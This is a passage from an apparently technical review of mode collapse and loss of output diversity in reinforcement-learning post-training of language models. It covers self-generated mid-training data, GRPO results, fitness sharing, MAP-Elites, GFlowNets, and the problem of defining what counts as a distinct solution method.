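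Developers can also add variety before reinforcement learning starts. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026) prompted Llama-3.2-3B to solve about 7,100 school mathematics problems in up to 64 ways. The prompts drew on the mathematician George Pólya's heuristics, such as working backwards or introducing an auxiliary quantity. For each problem and heuristic, they sampled 128 solutions, discarded those with wrong answers, and used a reward model to choose the one that best followed the heuristic. They fine-tuned the model on these solutions and then applied ordinary GRPO. STaR, the comparison method, also fine-tunes a model on its own correct solutions but doesn't prompt it for different approaches. The table shows averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

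| Preparation | Pass@1 before GRPO | Pass@64 before GRPO | Pass@64 after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.1 | 46.3 | 44.2 |
| STaR | 13.0 | 46.3 | 45.7 |
| 16 approaches per problem | 11.3 | 47.7 | 48.1 |
| 64 approaches per problem | 11.5 | 48.2 | 47.6 |

GRPO lowered pass@64 for the unprepared model but hardly changed it for the models that had learned many approaches. Most of their advantage therefore either existed before GRPO or came from avoiding the losses it usually causes. Learning many approaches also appears to improve accuracy with few attempts. On MATH-500, pass@2 after GRPO was 59.7 per cent for the model that had learned 32 approaches and 56.5 per cent for the unprepared model.

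Training on 463 problems solved in 16 ways each gave results about 7 per cent better, in relative terms, than training on the same number of examples drawn from 7,408 problems solved once. But the solutions had to be correct. When RRV and colleagues trained a model on varied solutions with wrong answers, it did worse after GRPO than an unprepared model on all six benchmarks, and adding more approaches didn't help.

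They argue that preparation prevents collapse because a policy split equally among N options changes less at each step as N grows. One update on a sampled option moves its probability in proportion to (1/N)(1 − 1/N), which is 0.25 for two options and about 0.06 for sixteen. Smaller steps delay the loss of a method, but nothing in later GRPO training pushes the probabilities back together, so the ordinary drift would resume over a long enough run.

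### What the outside signal has to supply

Frequency-dependent rewards cannot replace an external check on correctness. In the voting method by Ye and colleagues, an answer's reward is the share of the group that gave the same answer. Dividing that reward by the answer's frequency gives 1 for every answer, right or wrong, so the model has nothing to learn from.

An answer key shows which answers are correct but doesn't supply methods that the policy has lost. Those have to come from elsewhere, and the base model is a convenient source. In *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026) sample answers from both a base model and its instruction-tuned version. The tuned model rewrites the base model's answers, and filters remove those that are unsafe or ignore the instructions. The researchers then build preference pairs that favour answers adding something different,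 and train on them with DPO. Rewriting is sensible because a base model's answer may contain a good idea in a form that users would dislike.

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* goes further back, to pretraining. Its method attaches descriptions of meaning to the pretraining documents so that the model learns how those descriptions are distributed. It then preserves that distribution while teaching the model to follow instructions. The paper attributes the usual loss of diversity to fine-tuning data that are much less varied than the pretraining data, and finds that the loss gets worse as models grow. Both approaches bring in variety that the current policy no longer produces, as fresh real data do in repeated retraining.

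### Reinforcement that runs out

Reinforcement can also weaken as the system learns to predict results, without counting frequencies. *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, a forum post, proposes comparing each action's result with the value predicted for that action instead of with the policy's average. Once the prediction is accurate, the advantage is zero and reinforcement stops.

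Suppose each output's predicted reward starts at 0 and moves halfway to the actual reward each time the output is drawn. An output with a reward of 1 then earns advantages of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, which approach a total of 2 however often the policy draws it. If each draw changes only the drawn output's logit, two equally good outputs receive the same total boost and keep their original ratio. In the A, B, C example, the probabilities would move from 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 to 0.675, 0.270 and 0.055. B no longer loses ground to A for being drawn less often, but it doesn't catch up either. A 5.5 per cent error rate also remains, because the advantages shrink towards zero before the errors are eliminated. The calculation also assumes that the same output recurs many times, but language models almost never repeat a whole answer.

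### Older versions of the idea

Researchers in evolutionary computation faced the same problem decades ago, when populations of candidate solutions kept converging on a single peak. Fitness sharing divides each candidate's fitness by the number of similar candidates in the population. Suppose 90 candidates occupy two peaks with fitness 1 and 0.5. The populations balance at 60 and 30, where a candidate on either peak has a shared fitness of 1/60. Inverse probability scaling gives the same reward-proportional result. Fitness sharing needs a measure of distance and a radius within which candidates count as similar. If the radius is too wide, candidates on different peaks count as similar, and the method no longer protects the lower peak.

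Quality-diversity search removes the competition between modes. The best-known algorithm, MAP-Elites, divides the possible solutions into cells by chosen features, such as how often each of a walking robot's legs touches the ground. Each cell keeps its best solution so far, and a new candidate competes only with the solution in its own cell. A common type of solution therefore can't crowd out a rare one, even if the common type is fitter. However, someone has to choose the features in advance, and the search produces an archive of solutions rather than a policy that samples them.

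Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, train a policy to build objects step by step, producing each one with probability proportional to its reward. The total reward is like water that enters at the start and leaves at the finished objects, with each object receiving an amount equal to its reward. Training adjusts how the flow divides at each step until inflow and outflow match. In the earlier grid with two equally rewarded end points, 35 paths lead to one and 7 to the other. If the flow to each end point divides evenly among its paths, each path to the second carries five times as much as each path to the first, which cancels the difference in the number of paths.

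Sinha and colleagues note that such methods typically need specialised objectives, auxiliary networks or a learned estimate of the total flow. In their tests, FlowRL, a version for language models, collapsed onto one mode of a grid and missed the target distribution by as much as GRPO did, even though FlowRL's objective is to match that distribution. These results are weak evidence against FlowRL because they come from a paper on a competing method, but they show that training can miss the target even when the objective is right.

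Reward-proportional sampling has a version of the entropy problem, because many low-reward outputs can together take up most of the samples. If three outputs earn a reward of 1 and a million earn 0.001, the three good ones get only 0.3 per cent of the samples. Squaring the rewards before sampling raises this to 75 per cent. How well the method works therefore depends on the scale chosen for the rewards.

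### Who decides what is different?

Every method that counts or compares modes needs a definition of a mode. In HypoSpace, a program can tell whether two causal graphs are the same. In mathematics, two methods of solving a problem usually give the same final answer, so inverse probability scaling by final answer would treat them as one outcome and do nothing to preserve either method. Similarly, in the grid experiment by Sinha and colleagues, scaling kept both end points in use, but the policy still settled on a few of the possible paths to each, because the reward was scaled by end point and not by path.

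A wrong definition of what counts as a different method can reduce diversity. Suppose a classifier counts eight wordings of method A as eight methods, and method B as a ninth. Equal rewards then give each of the nine an equal share of the probability, so A gets 89 per cent and B gets 11 per cent. If B had started at 30 per cent, the correction would shrink it.

Rewarding improbable answers requires no classifier, but text can be improbable for reasons unrelated to the solution method. UCPO's formula uses the probability of the whole answer, and two long solutions can easily differ in log-probability by 20, a factor of almost 500 million. Applied literally to seven correct answers with τ at 0.2, the formula would give the least likely one 2.2 times its ordinary advantage and each of the others 0.8 times. The least likely answer may use a rare method, but it may also only be the longest. Lochab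 and colleagues measured a gain in distinct equations, which suggests UCPO does more than reward length, though different equations can belong to the same approach.

Rewarding variety directly has the same weakness. Lee and colleagues found that a reward for varied text reduced the number of distinct approaches. Measures of wording can also understate diversity. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* counts variety in meaning only among outputs that meet a quality threshold. By this measure, preference-tuned models were more diverse than base models, even though their vocabulary and sentence structure were less varied. This was because they produced more good outputs, not because the good ones were more varied. A method that restored the base model's variety of wording could therefore leave users with fewer useful alternatives.

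An equal split may not be the right goal even when the modes are well defined. Lochab and colleagues defend it with a worst-case argument. If some change makes one of three methods unusable, a policy that uses them equally keeps two thirds of its correct probability, whereas a policy with shares of 57, 29 and 14 per cent might keep only 43 per cent if it loses its most-used method. This is a good reason for balance when nobody knows which method will fail, but a weaker one when a method is known to be less reliable on other problems, because raising its share on those problems lowers pass@1.

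Remedies can also miss losses of diversity that the metrics used to design them don't measure. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper, examined the emotional arcs and types of opening in stories. Both narrowed even when the model was trained with techniques meant to preserve diversity. The paper tentatively attributes this to training that exploited and amplified implicit preferences in the feedback, which is consistent with the earlier arithmetic on small reward gaps. A reward for varied wording or embeddings can produce that variety while a slight preference for, say, hopeful endings still pushes every story in the same direction.
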